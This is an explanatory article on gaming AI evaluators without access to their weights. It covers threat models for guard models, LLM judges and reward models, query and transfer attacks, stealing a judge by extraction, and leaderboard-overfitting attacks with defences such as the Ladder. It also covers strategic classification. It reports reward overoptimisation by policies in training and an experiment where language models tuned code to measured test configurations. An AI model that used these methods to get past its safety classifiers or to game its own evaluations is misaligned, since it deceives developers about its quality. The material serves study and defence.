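# Gaming AI Evaluators Without Access to Their Weights: Threat Models and Evidence

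## Evaluators, attackers and what each attacker can see

An evaluator is a model or test whose output determines what happens to an input, such as whether an email reaches the inbox or which of two chatbots ranks higher. Somebody gains by raising such a score, and doing better work is not always the easiest way to raise it. Evaluator gaming means raising an evaluator's score without improving what the score is meant to measure.

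Much of the research on how well evaluators resist attacks assumes that the attacker has the evaluator's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The attacker can use the weights to calculate which change to an input would raise its score fastest. Most people with a reason to game an evaluator have less access. A spammer, or a developer who wants a higher place on a leaderboard, can only submit inputs and, at best, see the results.

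### Three kinds of evaluator

A classifier assigns an input to a category. An email spam filter, for example, labels each message "spam" or "not spam". AI companies use classifiers, usually called guard models, to check what people type into chatbots and what the chatbots answer. Cloudflare, which runs network services for other firms' websites, offers such checks through a product called Guardrails. Liao's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* explains that each prompt goes first to Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, which checks it against hazard categories such as non-violent crimes. The application's developer chooses which categories to block and which only to flag.

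An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score, compare or rank answers. For example, a teacher uses one when they paste an essay and a marking scheme into a chatbot and ask for a mark out of ten. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju et al., 2026) represents the judge as a function, R = P(X, C), where X is the set of things to assess, C is the context (instructions, criteria, perhaps worked examples) and R is the result, which can be a number, a label, a ranking or a written rationale. Because the context is part of the evaluator, the same language model with a different marking scheme is a different judge.

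A reward model gives an answer a number, and developers then train another model to raise that number. Its everyday trace is the chatbot screen that shows two replies side by side and asks which is better, since choices of that kind are the usual training data. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the standard training formula from the Bradley-Terry model of preference. Each answer has a hidden strength p, and the chance that a person prefers answer i to answer j is p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r, where r can be any number, gives

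P(i preferred to j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The reward model supplies r. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a single number. For a prompt x, a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r, training lowers the loss

L = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ).

If both answers get the same reward, σ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. A lead of 2 for the chosen answer lowers the loss to 0.13, and a lead of 2 for the rejected answer raises it to 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten to every reward changes nothing, and a reward of 7 means little by itself. The formula also uses only which answer people preferred, not why. If the people in the data tended to pick longer answers, the model can lower its loss by rewarding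 length.

A reward model usually gives no explanation, and its criteria come from its training data. A judge takes its criteria from the prompt, which makes it easier to reuse but also less consistent. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *JudgeStealer* that a judge's verdicts can shift with the wording of the prompt, the order of the answers and randomness in the output. The distinction is less clear in practice, because many developers now use LLM judges where they would once have used a reward model.

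Both kinds of evaluator can score one answer (pointwise evaluation), compare two (pairwise) or rank several (listwise). A pointwise judge might return a number from 1 to 5. A pairwise judge returns win, tie or lose, often against a fixed reference answer, and some chatbot leaderboards compute a win rate from these verdicts. With strong judges, the formats mostly agree. When Sun and colleagues converted single scores into comparisons and rankings, the results matched the judges' direct verdicts about 89% of the time, so an attacker who sees only scores can work out most of the comparisons too.

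### Four questions about an attacker

A threat model describes the attackers a system has to withstand. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) had full access to deployed systems with millions of users. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, they recommend starting with a threat model by asking who might want to abuse the system and with what capabilities. When the system is an evaluator, it helps to ask what the attacker wants, what they know, what feedback they get, and what resources each attempt takes.

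Attackers usually want a better outcome for a particular input. In *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026), the attacker starts with an existing answer and looks for style changes that raise an LLM judge's score without changing the meaning. Other attackers want a copy of the evaluator, either to save the cost of building one or to practise on. Attackers also differ in what they have to keep intact. Much research on image classifiers allows only changes too small for a person to notice, but Evtimov and colleagues object that real attackers are under no such restriction. A spammer can rewrite the entire message as long as the link still works.

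The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attackers by what they know about a system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing but may be able to query the model. A grey-box attacker falls in between, and might know the architecture but not the parameters. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical because they go through interfaces that exist for normal use. For gaming an evaluator, the weights are what matter, because attackers can use them to compute gradients. In this narrower sense, white-box access means having the weights, and black-box access means only being able to submit inputs and see outputs.

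The query budget is the number of inputs an attacker can submit before they run out of money or time or get caught. Published budgets vary widely. Yang and colleagues allow 25 interactions with a judge. NIST puts recent query attacks on classifiers at typically under 1,000 queries, and Sun and colleagues use about 300 or about 2,000 to copy a judge. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of running far more, over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says one of the three, DeepSeek, used part of its 150,000 or so exchanges to have Claude grade answers, in effect as a reward model. This is one company's account of its competitors. It also reports that when Anthropic banned an account, the reselling service behind it opened another, so a per-account limit makes a large budget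 more expensive but does not cap it.

Making attacks harder may be enough. Evtimov and colleagues apply the old security principle of work factor, the effort an attack requires, and advise designers to make attacks take far more effort than the defence did. They also report that attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even when they knew every software component and all of the model's parameters, but they give no counts. If the observation holds more widely, limiting the number of attempts is useful even against an attacker who knows the whole system.

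### The ladder of access

Feedback comes in grades, and it is convenient to think of them as a ladder:

1. No feedback at all. The attacker submits and never learns the result, or learns it too late to use.
2. Accept or reject only.
3. A score, which can show that an edit helped even when the verdict stays the same.
4. Probabilities for each category, or the judge's written reasons.
5. The evaluator's weights, which let the attacker compute gradients and practise in private as often as they like.

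How much an evaluator's written reasons help an attacker is debatable. They can identify the fault that lowered an answer's score, which the score alone cannot, but a language model's stated reasons may not match what determined the score.

The same classifier can reveal different amounts of information to different people. When Cloudflare's Guardrails blocks a prompt, the user gets the message "Prompt blocked due to security configurations", while the developer's log records which hazard category was responsible. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a moderation model that returns an overall yes-or-no flag, plus a flag and a score for each category, free of charge up to a rate limit. OpenAI also lets developers request these scores in the same call that generates a chatbot's text. Someone using an application built on this model may see only a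 refusal, but if they guess which classifier is behind it, they can open a developer account and read the scores directly.

The most careful map of such assumptions comes from Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers. Their taxonomy has four dimensions:

- whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt;
- what the interface returns: the label only ("hard label"), confidence scores for the few likeliest labels ("top-k"), or scores for every label;
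- how closely the attacker's own data resembles the target's training data, with no overlap, partial overlap or complete overlap;
- whether the attacker has enough of that data to train a useful model.

The grid has 24 cells if "no queries" is counted as a column beside the three types of feedback, and the survey found no published attack for half of them. The empty cells include every case in which the attacker has plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's. Suya and colleagues think this may be the most relevant case in practice, because people can collect roughly similar data from the internet but can rarely sample from a company's private training set.

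Top-k feedback was nearly as neglected, with only one earlier attack designed for it, although many commercial services return it. Suya and colleagues built a stronger attack that, with up to 100,000 queries, beat the earlier one but still did worse than an existing method that used only labels. In principle, the extra information cannot hurt an attacker, who is free to ignore it. Ranking levels of access by published success rates can therefore mislead, because those rates also depend on how much effort researchers have put into each level.

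The taxonomy needs some adapting to cover evaluators of text. It has no category for written reasons, and it leaves out targets that change during an attack, such as a reward model that its developers retrain. It does separate feedback from budget, which people easily confuse. Suya and colleagues give the example of a model running in an encrypted enclave on the attacker's own hardware, where the attacker can query it without limit but never sees the weights.

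In a query attack, the attacker submits an input, looks at the response, alters the input and tries again. If the evaluator returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from how small changes to the input affect the score. If it returns only labels, the attacker can start from an input that already passes and move it step by step towards the one they want.

A transfer attack requires no queries to the target evaluator. The attacker builds the input against a surrogate, a model they control and use as a stand-in, and then submits the finished input to the target. The attack works to the extent that the two models share weaknesses.

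Model extraction, also called model stealing, means training a surrogate to imitate the target using the target's answers. Sun and colleagues distinguish copying a model's behaviour in this way from recovering its components, such as its weights or architecture. Extraction does not raise scores by itself, but it gives an API customer a private model on which to test attacks. Suya and colleagues use the term "hybrid attacks" for attacks that combine surrogates with queries to the target.

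### Four attackers

Four positions cover most of the cases that come up in practice.

| Attacker | Feedback | Typical budget | Exposure to detection | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person who submits once | None, or a final verdict that comes too late to use | One attempt | Low: there is no pattern of queries to notice, though someone may inspect the input | Get one item past a filter or up a ranking |
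| An API customer who can repeat | A label, a score, probabilities or reasons, depending on the product | From 25 queries (Yang and colleagues) to about 2,000 (Sun and colleagues); millions with many accounts (Anthropic) | High: the provider can log every query and ban the account | Raise the score of chosen inputs, or copy the evaluator |
| A policy in training | A reward for each answer it samples | Often thousands or millions of batches of prompts (Lambert) | No bans; developers notice gaming only if they read the answers or check a second measure | None of its own: the training algorithm raises the reward |
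| A holder of the weights | Everything the evaluator computes, gradients included | As much as their own computers allow | None while practising; ordinary exposure on the live system | Any of the above, or finding worst cases for a defender |

Detecting an attacker who is an API customer depends more on the pattern of queries than on any single query. Anthropic describes a prompt that looks harmless alone but becomes conspicuous when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times. An attacker who sends 25 queries leaves much less of a pattern to detect. The attacker in Sun and colleagues' threat model also tries to make the queries resemble normal use.

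A policy is the model being trained, seen as a rule for producing answers, and it is an odd member of this list because it need not intend anything. In the training loop that Lambert describes, the policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights. In its simplest form the update is

Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(a | s),

where θ stands for the policy's weights, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives answer a to prompt s, and Ψ is a number for how good the answer was. The gradient runs through the policy's own weights. The evaluator contributes only to Ψ. Its weights may sit on the same computers, but the update makes no use of them, so the policy is on the score rung of the ladder, with a budget that few API customers could match and no account to lose.

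If exploiting a flaw in the reward model raises the reward, answers that exploit it become more common. If this goes far enough, it becomes reward overoptimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. Developers commonly limit the policy's drift by adding a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far its answers have moved from those of the starting model.

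Some defenders also have the weights. NIST says the main reason to analyse white-box attacks is to test against the worst case, and a company that wants to know how badly its own evaluator can fail has no reason to test it without using the weights.

### Who already has the weights

An outside attacker can get the weights of many evaluators. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, lists guard models with released weights, among them several versions of Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma. *AprielGuard* (2025) covers newer ones, including Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, and *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) includes the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard in its comparison. By contrast, *RSafe* (2025) classes OpenAI's moderation model as proprietary and closed.

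Attackers can have more access to an evaluator than an application's output suggests. When Cloudflare's Guardrails blocks users, they see one fixed sentence, which gives them only accept-or-reject access. But Liao identifies the model behind Guardrails as Llama Guard 3 8B, and Cloudflare still named the same model in documentation updated in August 2026. Anyone who knows that an application uses Guardrails can download that classifier and practise attacks on their own copy. Gmail's file classifier also has public weights.

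Some black-box studies include judges whose weights anyone can download. Yang and colleagues tested closed models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash alongside three downloadable ones from the Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen families, and treated all of them as black boxes. Sun and colleagues treated Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek V4 Pro the same way. This is a fair way to measure what black-box access allows, but the results understate what a determined attacker could try against the downloadable judges.

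Public weights are not always the whole evaluator. gpt-oss-safeguard has no default policy, so each operator writes its own, with its own categories and thresholds. An attacker who has downloaded the model but has not seen that policy is in NIST's grey area, as is one who has an LLM judge's weights but not its prompt. Checking a particular system therefore requires finding out which model and version it runs, whether the operator has fine-tuned it, and which instructions and cut-offs it uses. Cloudflare's customers, for example, each choose their own hazard categories, so an attacker who has downloaded Llama Guard still has to guess which ones a given application blocks.

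## Theory: how much each query reveals

An attacker without the weights does not know exactly which evaluator they face, and each response reduces that uncertainty. Theorists have used this idea to calculate how many queries an attack requires. Some results concern learned evaluators, such as a spam classifier, where the attacker looks for inputs that the model gets wrong. Others concern a fixed test set, where the attacker tries to reconstruct hidden answers, such as those behind a competition leaderboard. The mathematics is much the same, but an organiser can replace a test set with fresh questions, whereas a classifier's weaknesses last until somebody retrains it.

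### The fewest queries that could work

*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) treats black-box and white-box access as two ends of one scale. An attacker with unlimited queries could learn the classifier's answer to every input, which is as good as having the weights. The question is how few queries an attacker would need to do nearly as well.

In this model, a developer trains a two-class classifier on a random sample of m examples, and the attacker may move any input by a small fixed distance. The white-box error is the share of all inputs on which an attacker with the weights could cause errors. An attacker without the weights asks q yes-or-no questions of the form "does the classifier put this input in class 1?", choosing each question based on the earlier answers. The attacker must then commit to a perturbation, a fixed rule for changing every input. The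 query complexity is the smallest q that lets some attacker reach half the white-box error for at least 99% of the samples the developer might have drawn.

This attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task, the right answers and the learning algorithm. It lacks only the training sample and any random choices made in training. With those, it could rebuild the classifier without any queries.

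Theorem 1 gives a lower bound. Let s be the largest share of the possible classifiers that any single perturbation fools, where fooling a classifier means reaching half its white-box error. If the attacker may fail with probability κ, then

q ≥ log₂( (1 − κ) / s ),

which is roughly log₂(1/s) when κ is small. A counting argument shows why. After q yes-or-no answers there are at most 2^q possible histories, so the attacker can end up with at most 2^q different perturbations. Each one works on at most a share s of the classifiers, and together they cover at most 2^q · s. An attacker who wants to succeed on a share 1 − κ needs 2^q · s to be at least that large.

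Suppose no fixed perturbation fools more than one in a million of the possible classifiers. With κ at 1%, the bound is log₂(990,000), or 19.9, so the attacker needs at least 20 queries. If one perturbation fools half of the classifiers, the bound falls to about 1. If one fools nearly all of them, the bound falls to zero. Transfer attacks rely on this last case.

The same counting works for richer feedback. If the evaluator returned a score with 100 possible values, three queries would allow a million histories, so the minimum would drop from 20 queries to 3. A policy in training gets more than three scores in a single batch.

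### Why real attacks take longer

Query attacks on real classifiers often take hundreds of queries or more. To succeed with only 20, an attacker would have to find questions whose answers split the remaining possibilities in half every time, and finding them may take an infeasible amount of computation. Most attackers use a cruder method, trying small edits to an input they care about. They can usually predict that the filter will block the edited version too, so each answer reveals little.

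A query reveals less when the attacker can already predict the answer. One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin flip. If the attacker is already 99% sure of an answer, hearing it provides only 0.08 bits on average, so learning 20 bits at that rate takes about 250 queries. Real attackers also have to find out things that the theorem assumes they already know, such as how the developer trained the model.

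The definition does not fit every attacker, though. A spammer with one message can use every query on that message and does not need a rule that covers all inputs. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, measure the number of queries as a function of how many inputs the attacker wants to change. They also hold the attacker to a stricter standard, requiring it to find a successful change whenever one exists. For certain families of classifier, they prove that if such an attacker can succeed with few queries, then a developer can train a robust classifier from a moderate number of examples. So a good defence can exist even when a family of classifiers takes few queries to attack in this sense.

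### How much depends on the learning algorithm

Głuch and Urbanke compare learning algorithms on a toy task in which the two classes lie along two parallel lines. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. Attacking it takes a number of queries at least proportional to m, the size of the training sample. The label at any point depends only on the examples nearby, so a query at one end of the lines reveals almost nothing about the other end. (The proof is for an attacker who wants a certain fixed fraction of the white-box error, which may be more than half.)

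A classifier that separates the classes with a straight line is much easier to reconstruct. The attacker can find two points on the boundary by binary search, and two points determine a line, so the number of queries does not grow with m. Even so, a support vector machine, which puts the line midway between the classes, would make no errors on this task for perturbations of the size used in the proof, so reconstructing it would not help the attacker.

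Głuch and Urbanke also study a small quadratic neural network that is trained to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in d dimensions. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid. In earlier experiments by other researchers with 500 dimensions, the network had an estimated error of about 10⁻²⁰ on ordinary inputs, yet someone with the weights could cause errors on half of them with small shifts. Głuch and Urbanke prove a lower bound on the number of queries that is proportional to d, but only for a simplified picture of where the network errs. They conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack. Since it takes about d² numbers to describe an ellipsoid, they expect about d² queries to be enough. For 500 dimensions, the number of queries needed would then be between the order of 500 and the order of 250,000.

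Higher accuracy helps the defender only a little. Let δ be the classifier's ordinary error rate and η its white-box error. Suppose that, across the possible training samples, no input has more than a Cδ probability of being misclassified. Then the number of queries the attacker needs, q, is at least log₂(η / 3Cδ). With η at one half, δ at one in a million and C at 1, the attacker needs at least 18 queries, and halving δ adds one more.

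C matters more for evaluators of text because it measures how predictable their mistakes are. For example, reward models trained on the same preference data probably share a bias towards long answers. An attacker could guess this bias without querying the model, no matter how accurate the model is on ordinary answers.

### Bits leaked per query

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, propose a formula for attacks on language models:

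N ≥ log₂(1/error) / I.

N is the number of queries, and "error" is the probability of failure that the attacker will accept. I is the mutual information between the model's visible output and the target property, which is what the attacker wants to find out. It measures how much one output reduces the attacker's uncertainty about the target property on average. An output that settles a fifty-fifty question provides 1 bit, and one unrelated to the question provides 0. For an error of 1%, the formula gives 7 queries at one bit per query, 67 at a tenth of a bit and 665 at a hundredth.

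Tests of this theory covered seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three versions of OLMo 2 and two of Llama 4. The attacks tried to extract hidden text or get past refusals within 2,000 queries, and the experiments varied what the attacker could see. With only the text of the answer, attacks took about a thousand queries. Adding the model's numerical scores for each word (logits) reduced this to about a hundred, and showing the model's reasoning reduced it to a few dozen. These were chat models rather than evaluators, but the extra outputs resemble the category probabilities and written reasons that some classifiers and judges return.

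If the number of queries is inversely proportional to I, a plot of the two on logarithmic axes should have a slope of −1. For attacks that adapted to earlier responses, the average slope for each model was between −0.97 and −1.03. It ranged from −0.32 to 0.26 for attacks that tried one paraphrase after another without using the responses, and so could not benefit from extra information in them.

The measured differences are easier to trust than the formula. Suppose the target is a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, and one query returns the true answer. Then I is 1 bit and a single query leaves no error, but the formula requires at least seven. The mistake is in the proof's use of Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates error to information. For a yes-or-no target, the inequality never requires the attacker to collect more than one bit in total. Kaneko and Baldwin replace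 this bound with log₂(1/error), which grows without limit as the error shrinks.

The formula is not a strict minimum for noisy answers either. If each answer is independently right 60% of the time, I is about 0.029 bits, and the formula gives at least 229 queries for a 1% error, but a majority vote over about 130 answers achieves the same error. The overall pattern does hold for noisy answers. Weaker signals require more repetitions, and extra certainty takes relatively few more queries.

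The paper has a sounder version for targets with many possible values. If K values are equally likely, N is at least ((1 − error) · log₂K − 1) / I. With a million values, one bit per query and a 1% error, the minimum is 19 queries, close to the 20 in the earlier example.

There are two more reasons for caution. The analysis treats queries as independent draws, which suits a judge whose answers vary from run to run better than a classifier that always gives the same input the same label. The close fit in the experiments may also come partly from the choice of target, which was whether the attack succeeded, as a program determined from the model's reply. When successes are rare, N is large, and I is small because "failure" is usually the correct guess. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since the paraphrase attacks did not show the same slope.

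### Overfitting a hidden test set

In a typical machine learning competition, contestants submit predicted labels for a test set and a leaderboard shows what share of them match the hidden answers. Contestants can use their scores to learn about those particular answers, even though no model does the judging and so there is no learned weakness to find. Their leaderboard scores then rise while their accuracy on new data stays the same, which statisticians call adaptive overfitting.

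*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. Suppose there are 10,000 hidden labels, half "yes" and half "no", and the attacker submits 400 lists of random yes-or-no guesses. The scores cluster around 50%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The attacker then reverses every answer in the lists that scored below 50%, so a 49.6% becomes a 50.4%. All 400 lists are now slightly better than chance, with an average score of about 50.4%.

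The attacker then takes a majority vote on each label. On average, 201.6 of the 400 votes are right, with a standard deviation of 10, so the majority is right about 56.4% of the time. The final list scores about 56% on the leaderboard and would score 50% on fresh data. In Blum and Hardt's version, the attacker discards the lists that scored badly instead of reversing them, which would give about 54.5% here.

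When the number of submissions k is small compared with the number of labels n, the gain over chance is about (1/π) · √(k/n). Only picking the best of the 400 random lists would give about 51.5%, because the gain from selection grows with √(log k / n). Most of the gain therefore comes from combining the submissions. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, simulated the reversing attack on 1,000 labels, and the score rose from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions, close to the 79% predicted by the normal approximation.

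The attack uses only one bit from each score, whether it was above or below half, so showing fewer decimal places would not stop it. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) proves a related result for automated search, in which a program repeatedly proposes candidates and keeps whichever does better on a test. Even if each round reveals only which candidate did better, which is one bit, the search can inflate the score by an amount that grows with √(k/N), where k is the number of rounds and N the number of test cases, and no search method can exceed that rate. The result assumes that candidates can behave differently on different test cases.

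Gallego also ran such a search with three language models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, which rewrote programs for Apple graphics chips to make them faster. Of the 53 programs that improved on the measured configurations, 16 (30%) did not keep the improvement on a configuration held back until the end. Nobody had asked the models to game the test. In nine of the 16, the model had tuned the program to the measured configurations. One of these ran 8.14 times as fast as the original on those configurations but only 0.90 times as fast on the one held back. Two of the 16 failed only because the hardware left no room for improvement. The models received detailed timings, much more than one bit per round, so the experiment illustrates the problem but does not test the √(k/N) rate.

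### The Ladder algorithm

Blum and Hardt propose to defend leaderboards by publishing less. Their Ladder algorithm keeps a record of the lowest error rate published so far and handles each new submission as follows:

- If the new error rate beats the record by more than a fixed step η, the leaderboard publishes it, rounded to a multiple of η, and it becomes the record.
- Otherwise the leaderboard shows the old record again.

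This works well against coin-flip submissions because random lists seldom set records. In a run of 400, only six or seven lists would set a new record, even with no minimum step, and the attacker would learn very little about the others.

The proof again works by counting possible histories. An error rate lies between 0 and 1, so the record can fall by η only about 1/η times. A list of when the record fell and to what value contains everything the leaderboard reveals. For k submissions, this list takes at most (1/η + 2) · log₂(4k/η) bits. With η at 0.05, that is about 330 bits for 400 submissions and about 580 for a million.

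With a suitable η, the published record differs from the best submission's true error rate by at most the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whatever strategy the contestant uses. No method can do better than the order of √(log k / n), even if contestants choose all their submissions in advance. The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best result so far. Other researchers had shown, under a standard assumption about computational hardness, that no efficient method can give accurate scores for many more than n² adaptively chosen submissions. The Ladder avoids this limit by not scoring most submissions.

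The guarantee can be loose in practice. For 10,000 labels and 400 submissions, the proof gives an error margin of about 16 percentage points, far more than the 6 points that the coin-flip attack gains with no defence. The theorem is most useful with very many submissions and a large test set.

Because η is awkward to choose in advance, Blum and Hardt also offer a version without it, in which a submission must beat the record by about one standard error. They replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest, and the rankings hardly changed. That contest had shown little overfitting, so the replay is mainly evidence that the Ladder would have done little harm. Exact ranks meant little there anyway, because only two of the nine submissions just behind the leader were statistically distinguishable from it.

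### Attacks on the Ladder, and repairs

A contestant with many accounts can get around the Ladder, because the simplest version keeps a separate record for each account. Zheng shows that with M accounts the guaranteed margin grows to the order of (M · log k / n)^(1/3). Someone who opens a new account for every submission sees every score. Blum and Hardt had suggested keeping one record for each place on the leaderboard, regardless of who owns which account. Zheng also found that an attacker could climb steadily against the version without η by swapping two labels at a time. Someone with two accounts can defeat even a leaderboard that shows only exact ranks, by changing one label at a time and watching which account is ahead.

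*Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack that exploits record-breaking scores. A contestant submits one simple model for each available variable and notes which submission last broke the record. The contestant keeps that variable, tries adding each of the others, and repeats. On simulated data with 120 cases and 1,000 variables, none of them related to the outcome, ten rounds reduced the leaderboard's mean squared error to about 0.4, when an accurate value would have been about 1. This took nearly 10,000 submissions against a leaderboard set of about 40 cases. The Ladder's guarantee is too weak to be useful at that size, and it does not cover unbounded measures such as squared error.

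Their repair, LadderBoot, calculates the published score from random resamples of the test cases, which makes it harder to tell which submission beat the previous record. Fewer resamples mean more noise and better protection. An attacker could still average out the noise by submitting the same entry many times, so Chaibub Neto and colleagues recommend rejecting duplicates and limiting submissions.

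*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) describes a more general attack. The majority-vote attack stalls against the Ladder because random guesses soon stop setting records. But contestants often know some labels for certain, because some cases are easy. An attacker can start by getting these wrong on purpose and then correct a few more with each submission. These corrections keep raising the score to new records, and each record also reveals something about the random guesses on the remaining labels.

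Hardt's fix, the Shaky Ladder, adds random noise both to the comparison with the best score so far and to the published score. This improves the guaranteed margin from the order of n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4), ignoring logarithmic factors. For 10,000 labels, these rates are 0.046 and 0.025, before constants. Hardt also proves that no algorithm can beat the older rate if its published scores stay close to the actual test scores, so improving on that rate requires some noise. In simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n mostly neutralised the majority-vote attack. With 10,000 labels, that is 3 percentage points, which is large for contestants trying to measure small improvements.

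### Leaderboards with several criteria

Many current benchmarks for language models report results on several tasks, which users can weight as they like. Each weighting has its own record, so many more submissions set a record under at least one weighting. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) calculate how large the test set must then be to handle k submissions. For a fixed number of criteria, the test set has to grow only with log k, as it would if contestants ignored the feedback. Once the number of criteria reaches the order of log k, the test set has to grow with √k. Their Frontier Ladder publishes a result only if it clearly improves on the record under some weighting. With added noise, this method matches these rates up to logarithmic factors.

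They also attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks with between five and ten criteria. Each submission was a router that sent prompts at random to one of two existing models, and the final entry took a majority vote over the routers. In one condition, the leaderboard revealed only new records for the overall score. In the other, it revealed the task-by-task results of every router that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on every task. The 90th-percentile gap between the reused test data and fresh data over repeated trials averaged 4.1 percentage points with overall scores and 8.4 with task-by-task results. The attacker came first on the reused data but not on the fresh data in 49% of trials with overall scores and in 95% with task-by-task results. On one of the benchmarks, HELM Lite, these rates were 0.8% and 99.2%.

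These attacks used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others, far more than an ordinary developer would make. An earlier analysis of over a hundred Kaggle competitions found little sign of severe overfitting from normal use. One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that contestants who respond only to clear improvements are in effect applying the Ladder themselves. Allouah and Duchi note that this protection can weaken when there are many ways to be best, but they do not establish how often that happens in ordinary development.

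## Theory: whether hiding an evaluator reduces gaming

Every answer an evaluator gives reveals something about it, so secrecy becomes less effective with use. People disagree about how much it helps in the meantime. One intuition is that a secret rule is harder to game, just as a student cannot cram for an exam without knowing what is on it. Cryptographers usually start from the opposite position. Kerckhoffs's principle, which dates from the nineteenth century, holds that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

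Unlike a cryptographic key, an evaluator's weights are not short or random, and their owner cannot replace them in seconds. Some systems have a smaller secret, such as an LLM judge's private prompt or the secret components in Gmail's repaired file classifier. However, the marking scheme in a judge's prompt is much easier to guess than a random key.

Details of a hidden evaluator can also leak. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of SCHUFA, the German credit-scoring system, whose algorithm is secret. A data-donation project collected samples from the public to try to reverse-engineer it.

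### A loan example

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules when people can spend effort or money to change their features, the facts a rule uses. In the standard model, an institution publishes its rule first. Each person then finds the change that would get them accepted for the least effort or money, and makes it if acceptance is worth more to them than what they would spend. The change does not make them any more deserving.

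Suppose a bank lends on the basis of a credit score, and only people whose true score is at least 600 repay. A loan is worth £1,000 to every applicant, and raising a score by one point costs £10, so nobody will raise theirs by more than 100 points. If the bank approves everyone who reaches 600, people between 500 and 600 raise their scores to 600 and get loans that they will not repay. A bank that expects this sets the cut-off at 700. Applicants below 600 find it too expensive to reach, good applicants between 600 and 700 pay to reach it, and the bank makes no errors. But the good applicants bear the cost, which is £900 for someone with a true score of 610.

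Now suppose the bank keeps the 700 cut-off secret, and applicants conclude from their friends' results that it is 690. Someone at 650 pays to raise their score to 690, and the bank refuses them. Someone at 695 does nothing because they think they already qualify, and the bank refuses them too. The bank turns away every good applicant between 600 and 700, so a ten-point mistake causes errors across a 100-point range. Guessing 710 does much less damage, because most applicants overshoot the cut-off and pass.

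| Bank's cut-off | Applicants know it | Applicants guess 10 points too low | Applicants guess 10 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700, set with gaming in mind | No errors | Refuses good applicants from 600 to 700 | Refuses good applicants from 600 to 610 |
| 600, set without gaming in mind | Approves bad applicants from 500 to 600 | No errors | Approves bad applicants from 510 to 600 |

Secrecy hurts the bank that planned for gaming and helps the one that did not.

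### The price of opacity

Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as

err(f, f̂) − err(f, f),

where f is the institution's rule, f̂ is the applicants' estimate of it, and err is the share of people the institution gets wrong after they have responded. A positive price means that publishing the rule would have led to fewer errors.

Let E be the group of people whose result depends on whether they know the rule. Everyone in E passes if informed and fails if not. Nobody goes the other way, because informed applicants already pass whenever they can afford to. Secrecy therefore does two things within E. It causes new errors by shutting out good applicants, and it corrects old errors by shutting out bad ones. The corrections cannot outnumber the errors that the published rule was making, so the price of opacity must be positive if

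P(E) > 2 · err(f, f).

For example, if the published rule is wrong about 3% of people and secrecy changes the result for 10% of people, then at most 3% of people have an error corrected and at least 7% get a new error. The error rate therefore rises by at least four percentage points.

Ghalme and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with a single feature, much like the loan example. Simulated applicants learned the rule from between 4 and 4,096 examples of other people's results. With few examples, the price of opacity (the increase in error from hiding the rule) was about 50 percentage points. With more examples, it levelled off at about 30 points, even though the applicants' estimates were nearly perfect after about 30 examples. In a similar simulation, the increase was about 35 points in roughly half the runs and zero in the others, as expected if most of the added error comes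 from applicants guessing too low.

They also used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American peer-to-peer lending site, with simulated applicants who could change six features, such as how much of their card limit they used. When applicants knew the rule, a method designed to withstand gaming was about as accurate as an ordinary classifier on people who did not game (84%). When applicants had to guess the rule from examples, the method's accuracy was about nine points lower with few examples and about four points lower with 4,096. Many applicants changed their features in the right direction, but not enough to be approved. One woman would have got the loan with her true details, but nearly everyone she knew on the site had been refused, so she misjudged the rule, changed her details and was turned down.

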